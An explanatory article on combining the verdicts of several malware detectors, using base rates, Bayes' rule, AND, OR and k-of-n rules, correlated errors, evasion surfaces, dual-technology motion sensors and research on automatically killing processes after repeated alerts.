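# Requiring several malware detectors to agree: fewer false alarms and easier evasion

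## Detectors, rare attacks and ways of combining verdicts

Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing data or encrypting a victim's files for ransom. Security products look for it with detectors, which are rules, signature sets or trained models that label a file or running program malicious or benign. Most products have several detectors, which will not always agree, so each product needs a policy for combining their verdicts into one decision. One such policy is to act only when all the detectors, or enough of them, label the program malicious. Because one detector's verdict is then not enough, the product raises fewer false alarms, but malware that fools one detector is also more likely to escape. How well this policy works depends largely on how rare attacks are and how much harm a false alarm does.

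### What detectors examine

A program on disk is a file. When a user or another program starts it, the operating system loads it into memory and tracks it as a process, which can open files, contact other machines and start further processes (its children). Detectors can therefore use two kinds of evidence, the contents of the file and the behaviour of the process.

Static analysis examines a file without running it. Its simplest tool is the signature, a pattern that matches known malware. Signatures miss malware that is new or has changed enough, so products add heuristics (rough rules of suspicion) and machine learning. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a collection of data on 3.2 million files, shows the kind of information a static model uses. It represents each Windows program as 2,568 numbers, which describe features such as the file's size, how random its bytes look, whether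 it contains any of 76 telltale strings, and whether the certificate identifying its publisher is self-signed.

Dynamic analysis records what a program does while it runs. The detector's input is a trace, a sequence of actions such as file accesses and process creations. Researchers usually collect traces in a sandbox, an isolated environment where malware can do no damage. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that a product on somebody's laptop can't run every new program in a sandbox first, because that would take too long. It has to classify a program from its behaviour on the real machine, where any malware is already running.

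Most trained detectors produce a score, and whoever deploys the detector picks the threshold at which a score counts as malicious. Raising the threshold lowers both the false positive rate (the share of benign items flagged) and the detection rate (the share of malicious items flagged). The same trade-off applies to signatures, which have no score, because a broader signature catches more variants of an attack but also more harmless files. In *Security Software False Positives* (text/plain, 2026), Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft Defender, the antivirus software built into Windows, traces some of its false positives to overly broad signatures.

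A detection rate means little without its false positive rate. The static model that Joyce and colleagues trained detects 94.48% of malicious files at a false positive rate of 1%, but they add that many malware detection tasks need a false positive rate below 0.1%. The detection rate at a given false positive rate also depends on how the test set was chosen. Kaya and colleagues tested behavioural models on traces from real machines in 2018, again at a false positive rate of 1%. Models trained on sandbox traces, which catch about 95% of malware in sandbox tests, caught about 17%, and models trained on traces from real machines caught about 49%. Part of the drop occurs because earlier stages of the product have already dealt with the easy cases. When the researchers reshaped their sandbox test set to resemble the remaining cases, the detection rate fell from about 95% to about 60%, even though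 the traces still came from sandboxes.

### Why most alarms are false

A false positive rate of 1% sounds small, and whether it is small depends on the base rate, the share of all examined items that are malicious. What a person reading the alarms cares about is precision, the share of flagged items that really are malicious. Bayes' rule connects the two. With base rate b, detection rate d and false positive rate f:

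precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator counts true alarms and the denominator counts all alarms. In the standard medical example, a test gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and the disease affects 1 person in 10,000. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 sick people test positive, and so do 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 1% chance of having the disease. Most people guess far higher because they forget how many healthy people are tested, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

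Axelsson applied the rule to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a journal article from 2000. He imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations that produces about a million audit records (log entries of what users and programs do) a day. The site has one or two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records. With two intrusions, about 20 records in a million belong to an attack, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. He then grouped the records into "events" of ten, which gives 100,000 events a day, two of them attacks.

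If the detector's false positive rate is 1 in 100,000 per event, it raises one false alarm a day. If it also catches every attack, two-thirds of its alarms are real, a precision of 67%. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, precision is 58%. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day, which one security officer might just manage to review, but precision is only 2% even if the detector catches every attack. Axelsson thinks nobody would pay attention to the alarms by then. In this example, the hundredfold increase in the false positive rate reduces precision far more than missing 30% of the attacks does.

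Hence his conclusion that the false positive rate limits what such a system can do, and that at this site it must be below about 1 in 100,000. The figures check out, with two cautions. They are rates per event: a detector that judged every record separately at 1 in 100,000 would raise ten false alarms a day against the same two intrusions. And they assume the worse of his two attack rates. With one intrusion a day, the detector that catches everything has a precision of only half. (Anyone who looks up the conference version, Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, will find the two-thirds misprinted as 0.66%.)

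The figure of 1 in 100,000 is specific to the assumed site, but in other settings too, the false positive rate has to be about as small as the base rate before even half the alarms are real. Axelsson had no measurements of the base rate and called his probabilities subjective. Later data sets suggest that he did not exaggerate how rare attacks are. *OCR-APT* (2025) tested a detector of long-running intrusions on audit logs containing more than 80 million events. On average, malicious nodes make up less than 0.01% of the graphs built from those logs. This is a similar order of magnitude to Axelsson's base rate, although the attacks were exercises whose organisers set the proportion, and a node is not an event.

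By Bayes' rule, the number of true alarms per false alarm equals the odds of an attack, b/(1 − b), times the likelihood ratio, d/f. *When Benign Is Unverified* (2026) examines an indicator of injected code in computer memory that appears in every malware sample of one collection and in 53.4% of the benign ones, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 1.87. If 1% of items were malicious, only one alarm in 54 would be correct. A flag for network connections has a ratio of 17.8, but its precision at the same base rate would still be only 15%.

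The same problem affects detectors in newer fields. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that look for signs that an attacker has taken over an agent, a language model that carries out tasks by operating other software. One of them gives a hijacked session a higher score than a legitimate one about 88% of the time. If 2% of sessions were attacks, a rate a thousand times Axelsson's, it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. In the eleven earlier evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, so the precision measured on those sets is almost useless for predicting precision in use.

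### What a false alarm costs

At Axelsson's site, a person reads the alarms, and false ones waste that person's time and eventually erode their trust. Many products now respond automatically by blocking the file, quarantining it or killing the process, because ransomware can do its damage before anyone has opened the alert. Rhode, Burnap and Wedgbury (2021) observe in *Real-Time Malware Process Detection and Automated Process Killing* that a single false alert then kills a benign process and all its child processes, and the product cannot reverse the decision. Even a detector with good average accuracy can disrupt the user, since one false positive among 300 correct verdicts on a benign process is enough.

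If the process belongs to the operating system, the whole machine may stop working. In April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee released an update that mistook svchost.exe, a part of Windows, for a virus. According to Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file*, the antivirus software quarantined the file and the computer shut down. An Agence France-Presse report, *McAfee* (2010), describes machines rebooting endlessly at universities, hospitals and businesses. McAfee said the update affected less than half of one percent of its business customers. Still, IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* relays guesses of up to 300,000 affected machines and an estimate of 30 minutes' manual work on each. At the highest guess, that would be 150,000 hours of work.

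In November 2025 Microsoft Defender made a similar mistake about the same Windows component. York University's *Microsoft Defender False Positive Detections on PowerShell and svchost* (2025) reports repeated desktop notifications and possibly some webcams that stopped working, which were minor problems by comparison. The response to the false alarm mattered more than the error itself. The following spring an overbroad Defender signature labelled legitimate root certificates as malware. Windows relies on these certificates to decide whose software to trust. *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Defender removed the certificates from some systems and that some organisations rebuilt machines unnecessarily because they believed the infection was real.

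The security company Kaspersky lists an "extremely low false positive rate" among the requirements for its models. If no single detector achieves that rate while still detecting a useful share of malware, the obvious next step is to check with a second detector before acting on an alarm.

### Rules for combining verdicts

The AND rule flags an item only if every detector classifies it as malicious, while the OR rule flags it if any detector does. A k-of-n rule flags the item if at least k of the n detectors classify it as malicious, so OR is the case k = 1 and AND is the case k = n. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) lists the medical names for these rules, "believe the positive" for OR and "believe the negative" for AND. Broadly, requiring more detectors to agree reduces false alarms but misses more attacks, and the size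 of this trade-off depends on how far the detectors make the same mistakes.

Malware researchers often use a k-of-n rule to label their data. Joyce and colleagues label a file malicious when at least five antivirus products, out of about 70, detect it. The five must have no known ties to one another, since a product that licenses another's engine doesn't provide an independent verdict. They label a file benign if no product detects it, and discard the rest. A product protecting a live machine can't discard doubtful files and must decide how to handle them.

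These rules specify how verdicts combine, but not when the detectors run. All the detectors can run on every item, or they can run one after another in a serial pipeline, where an early verdict may end the examination. "Serial" means only that the detectors run in some order. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* uses "sequential testing" for two opposite policies, repeating the test on people who tested positive and repeating it on people who tested negative. Security pipelines can follow either policy or mix the two.

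| Pipeline | Verdict that ends the examination early | What the next stage sees | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the first alarm | Malicious | Everything not yet flagged | OR |
| Stops at the first benign verdict | Benign | Only what every stage so far has flagged | AND |
| Two thresholds | Either, if the score is extreme enough | Only scores in the middle | A mixture |

In the mixed pipeline, a stage has two thresholds. It flags items that score above the upper threshold and clears those that score below the lower one. Items in between, in the uncertainty band, pass to the next stage without a verdict. Fanshawe and colleagues call the medical version "believe the extreme". Kaya and colleagues describe a similar chain for security products, which starts with blocklists and signatures, then uses static models, then behavioural analysis. Each technique after the first runs only if the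 previous one was inconclusive.

The two pure pipelines are extreme cases of this one. If the lower threshold is so low that the first stage never clears anything, the pipeline stops only at alarms and follows the OR rule. If the upper threshold is so high that the first stage never flags anything outright, the later stage must confirm every suspicion, which is the AND rule. Most real settings lie between the two, and a vendor can move towards either rule by adjusting the two thresholds, without redesigning the pipeline.

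When attacks are rare, designers also have a reason to clear benign items early. On Axelsson's site, all but two of 100,000 events a day are benign, so a pipeline that stops only when a detector raises an alarm has to run every detector on almost every event. If the pipeline stops at a benign verdict instead, a first detector that needs little computation can clear most of the traffic, and the more demanding one runs only on the rest. One testing strategy for latent tuberculosis works the same way, starting with a skin test and sending only the people who react to it for a laboratory assay.

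The saving depends on a benign exit, a point where one stage can clear an item so that it skips the later stages. If the skin test misses an infection, nobody orders the assay, however good the assay is. Rhode and colleagues observe the same problem in two-stage malware models, where malware missed by the light first model never reaches the heavier second one. A pipeline that stops only at alarms has no benign exit before its last stage. A pipeline with two thresholds has one for items that score below the lower threshold, which is easy to overlook in a product described as layered.

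## How requiring agreement changes false alarms, missed attacks and the attacker's task

The simplest case of the AND rule has two detectors, A and B. Suppose that their errors are independent within each class. Among benign processes, a false alarm from A then makes a false alarm from B no more likely, and among malicious processes, a miss by A makes a miss by B no more likely. (Over all processes together the two verdicts are still related, because any useful detector responds to malice.) With f for a false positive rate and d for a detection rate, both kinds of rate multiply under the AND rule:

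f(A AND B) = f(A) × f(B)

d(A AND B) = d(A) × d(B)

Tao and Veldhuis use the same products in *Hybrid Fusion for Biometrics* for any number of systems that check a person's identity, with "accept" in place of "flag". Under the OR rule, the miss rates multiply instead, so the combined miss rate is low, but the combined false positive rate is nearly the sum of the two detectors' rates.

The AND rule looks attractive because detectors usually have false positive rates close to 0 and detection rates closer to 1. If the detectors' errors are independent, adding one with a 1% false positive rate and a 90% detection rate removes 99% of the false alarms and loses a tenth of the detections.

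### A million process launches

Suppose an organisation's computers launch a million processes a day, of which 10 are malicious, half the base rate Axelsson assumed. Detector A catches 95% of malicious processes and detector B catches 90%, and each has a false positive rate of 1%. The figures below are daily averages.

| Rule | False alarms | Malicious processes caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
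| A alone | 10,000 | 9.5 | 0.09% |
| A OR B | 19,900 | 9.95 | 0.05% |
| A AND B, independent errors | 100 | 8.55 | 7.9% |
| A AND B, B repeats 30% of A's false alarms | 3,000 | 8.55 | 0.28% |
| A AND B, B repeats all of A's false alarms | 10,000 | 8.55 | 0.09% |

If the errors are independent, requiring B to agree removes 99% of A's false alarms and loses about one detection a day. The detectors' likelihood ratios, 95 and 90, multiply to 8,550, but only about one alarm in 13 is real because malicious processes are so rare. A third independent detector with B's rates would cut false alarms to one a day and the detection rate to 77%, and most alarms would then be real.

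The last two rows show how much this depends on the detectors raising false alarms independently. If B repeats 30% of A's false alarms, the AND rule raises thirty times as many false alarms as the product predicts. If B repeats all of them, requiring B to agree removes no false alarms and still misses some attacks that A detects, so the organisation would do better with A alone.

### When detectors make the same mistakes

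Without independence, the second factor has to be a conditional rate, the probability that B flags a benign process given that A has already flagged it:

f(A AND B) = f(A) × P(B flags | A flags, process benign)

If the two detectors' false alarms are independent, the conditional rate equals B's ordinary false positive rate, which is 1% in the example. In general, the joint rate can be anywhere from zero to the smaller of the two false positive rates. Measuring B's false positive rate separately therefore gives little information about how many of A's false alarms B will reject.

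There is good reason to expect the conditional rate to be higher than 1%. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, model two intrusion detectors that fail independently on any particular attack, but assume that some attacks are harder to detect than others. Averaged over all attacks, the probability that both detectors miss an attack is the product of their miss rates plus a covariance, which is positive when attacks that are hard for one detector tend to be hard for the other. The same algebra applies to false alarms, with benign programs in place of attacks.

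Adding detectors reduces false alarms much less than multiplying their rates suggests if they all flag the same benign programs. Suppose that one benign launch in thirty is of a program that does some of the things malware does, such as an installer or an administrator's tool. Each of two detectors flags 30% of these launches, independently of the other, and no other benign launches. Each then has a false positive rate of 1%, as in the example. Both flag 9% of these launches, or about 3,000 a day, which is the 30% overlap in the table. Requiring a third detector of the same kind to agree would still leave 900 false alarms a day, while the product rule predicts one.

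Littlewood and Strigini say that claims of independent failure are "rarely (if ever) correct". In some experiments on programs that separate teams had written for the same task, the covariance was far larger than the product, but the combinations were still much more reliable on average than single programs. Two detectors with opposite weaknesses could have a negative covariance, and would then fail together less often than independent detectors.

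Biometric tests suggest that adding a different kind of evidence helps more than adding another algorithm that examines the same data. *Studies of Biometric Fusion*, by the US standards institute NIST, held the false accept rate at 0.01%. Combining a fingerprint with a face reduced the rate of wrongly rejected people by 64–85%, compared with 8–33% for combining different matching algorithms on the same data. The study did not test malware detectors, and its better methods combined scores rather than yes-or-no verdicts. But a second malware model trained on the same features as the first seems more like a second matching algorithm than a second kind of evidence.

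In this example, correlation between the detectors affects the detection rate less than the false alarm rate. With individual detection rates of 95% and 90%, the share of malware that both flag must be between 85% and 90%. The AND rule works slightly better when the detectors miss the same malware, because fewer items are missed in total. So a product team that measures only the combined detection rate on a test set could find it close to the predicted 85.5% and still be wrong about the false alarms by a factor of a hundred.

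### Comparing rules at the same false positive rate

Daugman, in *Combining Multiple Biometrics*, warns that a strong test can do better alone than in combination with a weaker one. In his example, the weak test wrongly accepts 1 in 100 impostors and wrongly rejects 1 in 100 genuine users, while the strong test makes each error once in 1,000 trials. Over 100,000 impostors and 100,000 genuine users, the strong test alone makes 200 errors. The AND rule, which accepts only people who pass both tests, wrongly accepts one impostor but wrongly rejects 1,099 genuine users. Its total of 1,100 errors is 5.5 times that of the strong test alone. The OR rule, which accepts anyone who passes either test, also makes 1,100 errors, but it wrongly accepts 1,099 impostors and wrongly rejects one genuine user.

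This total is the wrong measure for malware, because it assumes that impostors are as common as genuine users. In the example with a million launches, the AND rule reduces the total from about 10,000 errors to about 101. Daugman's advice to adjust the thresholds when combining tests still applies, however. The table above compares an AND rule that raises 100 false alarms with a single detector that raises 10,000, which is unfair to the single detector. If the organisation can tolerate only 100 false alarms a day, it could also make A stricter, or make both detectors stricter and use the OR rule.

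To compare these options, we assume that each detector's benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that its malicious scores follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation and a higher mean. We also assume that the two detectors' scores are independent within each class. The threshold for a 1% false positive rate is then 2.33. To catch 95% of malware at that threshold, A's malicious scores must average 3.97. For B to catch 90%, its malicious scores must average 3.61.

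At a false positive rate of 0.01%, A alone has a threshold of 3.72 and detects 60% of malware. Under the OR rule, each detector can have half that rate, 0.005%, which requires a threshold of 3.89. A then detects 53% of malware, B detects 39%, and at least one of them detects 71%. Under the AND rule, both detectors can keep their original thresholds.

| Rule, at 0.01% false positives | Ordinary malware | Malware that always fools A | Malware that always fools B |
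|---|---|---|---|
| A alone, stricter threshold | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| A OR B, stricter thresholds | 71% | 39% | 53% |
| A AND B, original thresholds | 85.5% | 0% | 0% |

Against ordinary malware, the AND rule is clearly the best of the three. That result supports the rule more strongly than the drop from 10,000 false alarms to 100, which any detector can achieve with a stricter threshold. Tao and Veldhuis search for the pair of thresholds that gives the highest detection rate at a fixed false accept rate. In this example, that would raise the AND rule's detection rate only to about 86%, and dividing the OR rule's allowance unevenly would gain almost nothing. They also report that thresholds chosen as if the systems were independent usually work well even when they are not, although the predicted error rates may be wrong.

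The order is reversed in the other two columns. If attackers can fool A completely, the AND rule detects nothing, while the stricter OR rule still detects 39%. If they do this in more than about 27% of attacks and leave the rest unaltered, the OR rule detects more overall. Adding B as a confirming detector is a mistake if attackers fool B in more than about 30% of attacks, because the AND rule then detects less than A alone would at the same false positive rate.

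These percentages depend on the normal curves, which may fit real scores poorly 3.7 standard deviations from the benign mean, beyond which only one benign score in 10,000 lies. They also assume independence. With a 30% overlap, the AND rule would no longer meet the 0.01% limit at its original thresholds. The exact crossing points are therefore rough, though their existence follows from the rules themselves.

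A product that has access to the detectors' scores can combine them directly instead of first reducing each to a verdict. Under the same assumptions, the best weighted sum of the two scores detects about 95% of malware at a 0.01% false positive rate, because a very high score from one detector can make up for a mediocre score from the other. In a comparable case from physical security, an algorithm that fuses data from several intrusion sensors improved detection and reduced nuisance alarms in every environment tested except a water intake (Sandia National Labs, 2025).

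However, attackers can also evade a weighted sum. In this example, if they make A score their malware the way it scores benign programs, the sum detects only about 10% of it. If they push A's score far below the benign average, that score can cancel even strong evidence from B.

### Blind spots and the cost of evasion

An attacker can produce many versions of a malicious program that still do their job. The versions that a detector misses are its blind spot. With two detectors under the AND rule, a version escapes if either detector misses it, so the evasion surface (the set of versions that escape) is the union of the two blind spots. Under the OR rule, a version escapes only if both detectors miss it, so the evasion surface is the intersection. Under a k-of-n rule, a version escapes when at least n − k + 1 detectors miss it.

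Adding a detector under the AND rule can never shrink the evasion surface, however good the detector is, while adding one under the OR rule can never enlarge it.

The rule also affects how long evasion takes. Suppose an attacker needs at least a week to make a version of the program that evades A and at least a month to make one that evades B. Under the AND rule, the attacker only has to evade one detector, so a week is enough. Under the OR rule, the attacker has to evade both, which takes at least a month. A month may be enough if the same change evades both detectors, but if each requires its own changes, the work may take about five weeks. If the changes that evade A make B more likely to flag the program, there may be no version that evades both.

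Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar range of effort for an attacker who wants to break into all of several servers. If each server has its own well-chosen password, the effort grows with the number of servers, but if all of them share a flaw, the extra servers add hardly any work. Shared weaknesses therefore harm both rules. The AND rule loses its main benefit when detectors raise the same false alarms, and the OR rule loses its main benefit when they miss the same attacks.

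The argument also works when a detector misses a given attack only some of the time. If A misses an attack 5% of the time and B always misses it, the AND rule always misses it and the OR rule misses it 5% of the time. The AND rule misses any given attack at least as often as the worse detector for that attack, and the OR rule misses it at most as often as the better one. A measured detection rate is an average over some mixture of attacks, and Littlewood and Strigini note that the mixture "is under the control of attackers". An adaptive attacker can send only attacks that at least one detector misses.

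The comparison of union with intersection holds when both detectors' thresholds stay fixed. If the designer keeps the OR rule's false alarms down by requiring stronger evidence before either detector raises an alarm, both blind spots grow. A program that looks moderately suspicious to both detectors may then escape the OR rule, although the AND rule with its original thresholds would have caught it. Such programs are why AND detects 85.5% of ordinary malware in the example and the stricter OR only 71%. The OR rule's advantage is against malware designed to look harmless to one of the detectors.

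Gu, Cárdenas and Lee (2008), in *Principled Reasoning and Practical Applications of Alert Fusion in Intrusion Detection Systems*, point out that an OR rule can overwhelm the analyst with alarms. Their example of an AND rule is a computer worm signature that matches only if every one of a set of byte strings appears in the network traffic, so a worm that lacks one of the strings doesn't match.

*You Cannot Escape Me* (2023) addresses how attackers evade the rules that companies use to search their logs for attacks. It proposes keeping the existing rules, running trained classifiers beside them and merging the alerts from both, so that an attacker who evades a rule can still trigger a classifier. This design relies on evasive versions of an attack still looking much like the original.

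### Which stage an attacker has to fool

An attacker can evade a serial pipeline that follows the AND rule by fooling any one of its stages. Malware that triggers the first detector but fools the second still escapes detection. People sometimes say that the attacker has to fool only the first stage, which is true but makes the later stages sound safer than they are. The order of the stages doesn't affect the final verdict if each detector's own verdict doesn't depend on that order.

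Pipelines with two thresholds are a partial exception, because an attacker who relies on a weak later stage must still keep the first stage's score below the upper threshold.

Attackers nevertheless usually target the first stage, for practical reasons. It tends to be the lightest detector, and a light detector generally uses less evidence. It also often runs on the victim's machine, which lets anyone with a copy of the product test changes privately. Tests against a later stage on the vendor's servers may leave traces that the vendor can study.

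Finally, fooling the first stage leaves less evidence for an analyst to find after the attack. The later stages have no record of the process, whereas if malware fools only the second stage, the first has already logged it as suspicious. The missing records may also distort the vendor's statistics, because a second stage measured only on malware that the first stage passed on can appear to catch nearly everything.

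### The best rule when attacks stay the same

AND and OR are two of the 16 possible rules for combining the verdicts of two detectors. The detectors can produce four combinations of verdicts, and a rule may flag any set of these. With n detectors there are 2ⁿ combinations and 2 to the power 2ⁿ rules. *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers* (Barreno, Cárdenas and Tygar, 2007) shows how to find the best rules without trying them all.

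Their method rests on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result from 1933. The likelihood ratio for each combination of verdicts is the share of malicious items that produce it divided by the share of benign items that produce it. The method flags combinations in order, starting with the highest ratio, until it reaches the allowed false positive rate. If flagging the whole of the next combination would exceed that rate, the method flags a random fraction of the items that produce it. By the lemma, no other rule based on the same verdicts detects more malicious items at the same false positive rate. For the two detectors in the example, with independent errors, the combinations are as follows.

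| Verdicts | Share of malicious processes | Share of benign processes | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 85.5% | 0.01% | 8,550 |
| Only A flags | 9.5% | 0.99% | 9.6 |
| Only B flags | 4.5% | 0.99% | 4.5 |
| Neither flags | 0.5% | 98.01% | 0.005 |

Flagging only the first row gives the AND rule. Adding the second row gives A alone, and adding the third gives the OR rule. No step gives B alone, which has the same false positive rate as A but detects less.

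Barreno and colleagues prove that AND and OR always appear in the optimal sequence if the detectors' errors are independent within each class and every detector flags malicious items more often than benign ones. Under these conditions, the ratio is highest when all detectors flag the item and lowest when none do. If the limit on false alarms is low enough, the best rule is therefore AND, or a rule that flags a random subset of what AND would flag.

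If the detectors' errors are not independent, disagreement can be better evidence of an attack than agreement. In one of the paper's examples, both detectors flag 32.5% of malicious items and 10% of benign ones, and only the first flags another 37.5% of malicious items and another 10% of benign ones. The AND rule is therefore not optimal. In another example, one of the optimal rules flags an item whenever the two detectors agree, even if they agree that it is benign. Such cases may be rare, but weighted voting with positive weights can't express either rule, so a product that only counts votes can't use them.

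The method needs the frequency of every combination of detector verdicts, and the number of combinations doubles with each added detector. The researchers ran it on 20 detectors in less than a minute but estimated that 40 would take almost a year and a half. They tested the method on four public data sets, three of them about thyroid disease, and the combined rules did better on new data than each of the five individual classifiers. Many combinations are also rare, and a product with a false positive rate of 0.01% has to estimate the frequencies of those for which it has the fewest benign examples.

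A more basic limit for security is that their analysis starts by assuming that examples come from a fixed distribution. The benign column of the table may change slowly as people install new software, but the malicious column depends on what attackers send, and they can change that in response to the rule. If they learn to fool A in just over 5% of attacks, an alarm from B alone becomes stronger evidence than an alarm from A alone, and the second and third rows change places.

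The first row stays at the top until attackers fool A in about 99% of attacks, because benign processes so rarely trigger both detectors. Up to that point, an analyst who recalculated the table would still find that AND was the best way to combine these verdicts at a false positive rate of 0.01%, although by then it might catch almost nothing. Catching more attacks at that rate would require different thresholds or different detectors.

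Hu, Chen and Zhu (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion*, model an attacker who knows the detector and can distort what it observes, but incurs a penalty that grows with the statistical distance between the distorted and the original behaviour. Suppose the detector does not account for this distortion. If the penalty is extremely large, the attacker leaves the evidence alone and the classical result holds. If there is no penalty, the detection rate falls to zero.

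For cases in between, solving the model's equation gives the attacker's best choice. A detector that catches 85.5% of undistorted attacks would catch about 68% with a penalty weight of 1 and about 10% with a weight of 1/4. Adjusting the detector's rule for the expected distortion improves detection, but the detector still does worse than it would without an attacker. The model measures the distance between probability distributions, not the work of rewriting malware, so its results don't show how AND and OR compare in practice. They do show that a rule that is optimal for past attacks can be useless against an attacker who can easily change them.

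### Motion sensors that need two signals

Designers of burglar alarms face the same choice. A dual-technology motion sensor combines two kinds of sensor in one case, often one that detects body heat and one that emits microwaves and detects movement from their reflections. Most models raise an alarm only if both sensors respond within a few seconds of each other. *Intrusion Detection Systems and Subsystems* (Bowen, Sohinki and Potter, 2017), a guide for sites licensed by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains that this is meant to reduce nuisance alarms, since different things disturb the two sensors.

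Their figures follow the product rule. If two sensors each detect an intruder with probability 0.95, both detect the intruder with probability 0.90, which may be too low for some facilities. They also warn about shared errors. Drafts can disturb both ultrasonic and heat sensors, so combining them may cause false alarms in a drafty room. Drafts do not affect microwaves, so pairing a microwave sensor with the heat sensor would work better there.

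According to the guide, an intruder who defeats either sensor in a dual-technology unit has defeated the unit, and it should never replace two separately installed sensors where security needs are high. If nuisance alarms make a dual-technology unit necessary, Bowen and colleagues recommend another sensor nearby that covers the same area and protects the unit. The US Department of Defense (DoD, 2025) notes in its design criteria for electronic security systems that most dual-technology sensors leave the factory set to "and". It requires the "or" setting if they are used in certain high-security areas, such as rooms for handling the most sensitive intelligence.

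## Killing a process only after repeated alerts

A single detector can judge a process repeatedly while the process runs, and a product can wait for several of these verdicts to agree before it acts. Rhode and colleagues tested this idea in a system that kills suspicious processes automatically. Their model scores each process using measurements such as its processor use, memory use, and the bytes it reads and writes. It updates the score whenever it has new measurements, ideally every second.

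### Why one wrong score is fatal

A system that kills at the first alert follows an OR rule over time, because one malicious verdict at any moment is enough. Suppose that each score of a benign process has a probability f of being a false alert, independently of the other scores. The probability that the system kills the process within n scores is then

P(killed) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A system that scores each process once a second produces 300 scores per process in five minutes. With a false positive rate of 0.1% per score, the system kills 26% of benign processes in that time, and with a rate of 1% it kills 95%.

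Ordinary training doesn't prepare a model for killing processes at the first alert, because it averages the errors over all the scores. Rhode and colleagues tested a recurrent neural network, a type of model designed for sequences. It correctly classified 79.7% of the individual measurements of benign processes in the test set, but only 59.6% of benign processes survived when the first alert killed the process. The detection rate rose from 82.9% to 90.2%, since malware also had more chances to trigger an alert.

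### Rolling means and alert counts

The researchers tried two simple filters on the model's verdicts. A rolling mean averages the last few verdicts, counting malicious as 1 and benign as 0, and the system kills the process when the mean reaches 1. With a window of two, this takes two alerts in a row. An alert threshold counts all the alerts since the process started, and the system kills the process at the second, third or fourth alert, however far apart the alerts are.

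In the example with a 0.1% false positive rate, requiring two alerts at any time would reduce wrongful kills within five minutes from 26% to 3.7%, and requiring two in a row would reduce them to about 0.03%. The difference matters more for long-running programs. A text editor that stays open for eight hours receives 28,800 scores and about 29 false alerts, so a detector that never resets its count will almost certainly kill it, whether the limit is two or four. The rolling mean drops old alerts, but for the same reason it can miss malware whose suspicious activity comes in short, separate bursts.

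A third option, averaging all the verdicts since the process started, would suit long-running benign programs. Rhode and colleagues rejected it without testing it, for two reasons. If the system waits until the process ends to take the mean, the damage is already done. An attacker can also dilute the average with harmless activity. After 50 seconds of benign behaviour, the system would need 50 seconds of malicious behaviour before it reacted.

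### What the second alert changed

Rhode and colleagues collected 3,604 benign and 2,792 malicious applications and ran them in a virtual machine, a simulated computer. They started each malicious application alongside up to 35 benign ones, with up to 95 processes running at once. The test malware came from a more recent collection than the training malware. Every process that a malicious application started counted as malicious, even an ordinary copy of Excel.

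A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, had the best overall score on the test set. It used 37 features, 26 about the process and 11 about the whole machine.

| Alerts required | Benign processes spared | Malicious processes killed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.2% | 92.5% |
| 2 | 81.5% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 84.0% | 82.8% |
| 4 | 85.4% | 75.0% |

Requiring a second alert was worthwhile because it spared another 14% of benign processes and less than 5% of malicious ones. Requiring a third and fourth was not worthwhile, since together they spared another 4% of benign processes and 13% of malicious ones.

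The differences between the rows suggest why. About a third of benign processes triggered at least one alert, and 44% of those never triggered another. But almost 80% of the benign processes that triggered two alerts went on to trigger four. Requiring a second alert seems to filter out momentary errors, leaving mostly programs that the model consistently mistakes for malware. This is an extreme form of the correlation problem from the previous section, because the "detectors" that have to agree are the same model applied repeatedly to the same program. The growing loss of detections may come from malicious processes that end after triggering only a few alerts.

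The rolling mean performed similarly, sparing 78.9% of benign processes and killing 89.4% of malicious ones with a window of two. It is slightly odd that it spared fewer benign processes than the count did, because any process with two alerts in a row also has two alerts in total. The software may have handled the first few scores differently from the published formula, or averaged graded scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. The small difference between the two filters is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

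It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from requiring agreement, because the methods the researchers list don't include a forest that kills a process after one alert but uses a stricter score threshold.

18% is far too many benign processes to kill, and Rhode and colleagues say the system isn't ready for real use. (Their abstract gives a false positive rate of 14%, but the table for the same model and the discussion later in the paper both imply 18%.) At the rates in the table, the two-alert forest would kill about 185,000 benign processes to stop about nine malicious ones in the earlier example of a million launches a day. Tuning on the validation data would not have revealed the problem, because the same forest spared 95% of benign processes on that set, whose malware came from the same collection as the training malware.

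A different model came closer to an acceptable rate on the test set. Instead of classifying a process, it estimates the value of killing it, and the system kills only if the estimate is positive. For training, the researchers calculated this value as

value = (2y − 1) × (1 + N) × (1 + y × e^(−t))

Here y is 1 for malware and 0 for a benign process, N is the number of child processes, and t is the time in seconds. Killing a benign process with five children has a value of −6, because all six processes end. Killing malware with no children has a value of 2 at the start and about 1.01 after five seconds, so acting faster adds much value only in the first few seconds.

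With a rule that required four alerts, the value model spared 95.0% of benign processes and killed 56.0% of malicious ones. Without the rule, it spared 80.6% and killed 72.5%, so the rule removed about three-quarters of the wrongful kills and lost nearly a quarter of the detections. The extra alerts alone do not explain the difference from the two-alert forest, because the models also differ. The forest spared only 85.4% of benign processes when it required four alerts.

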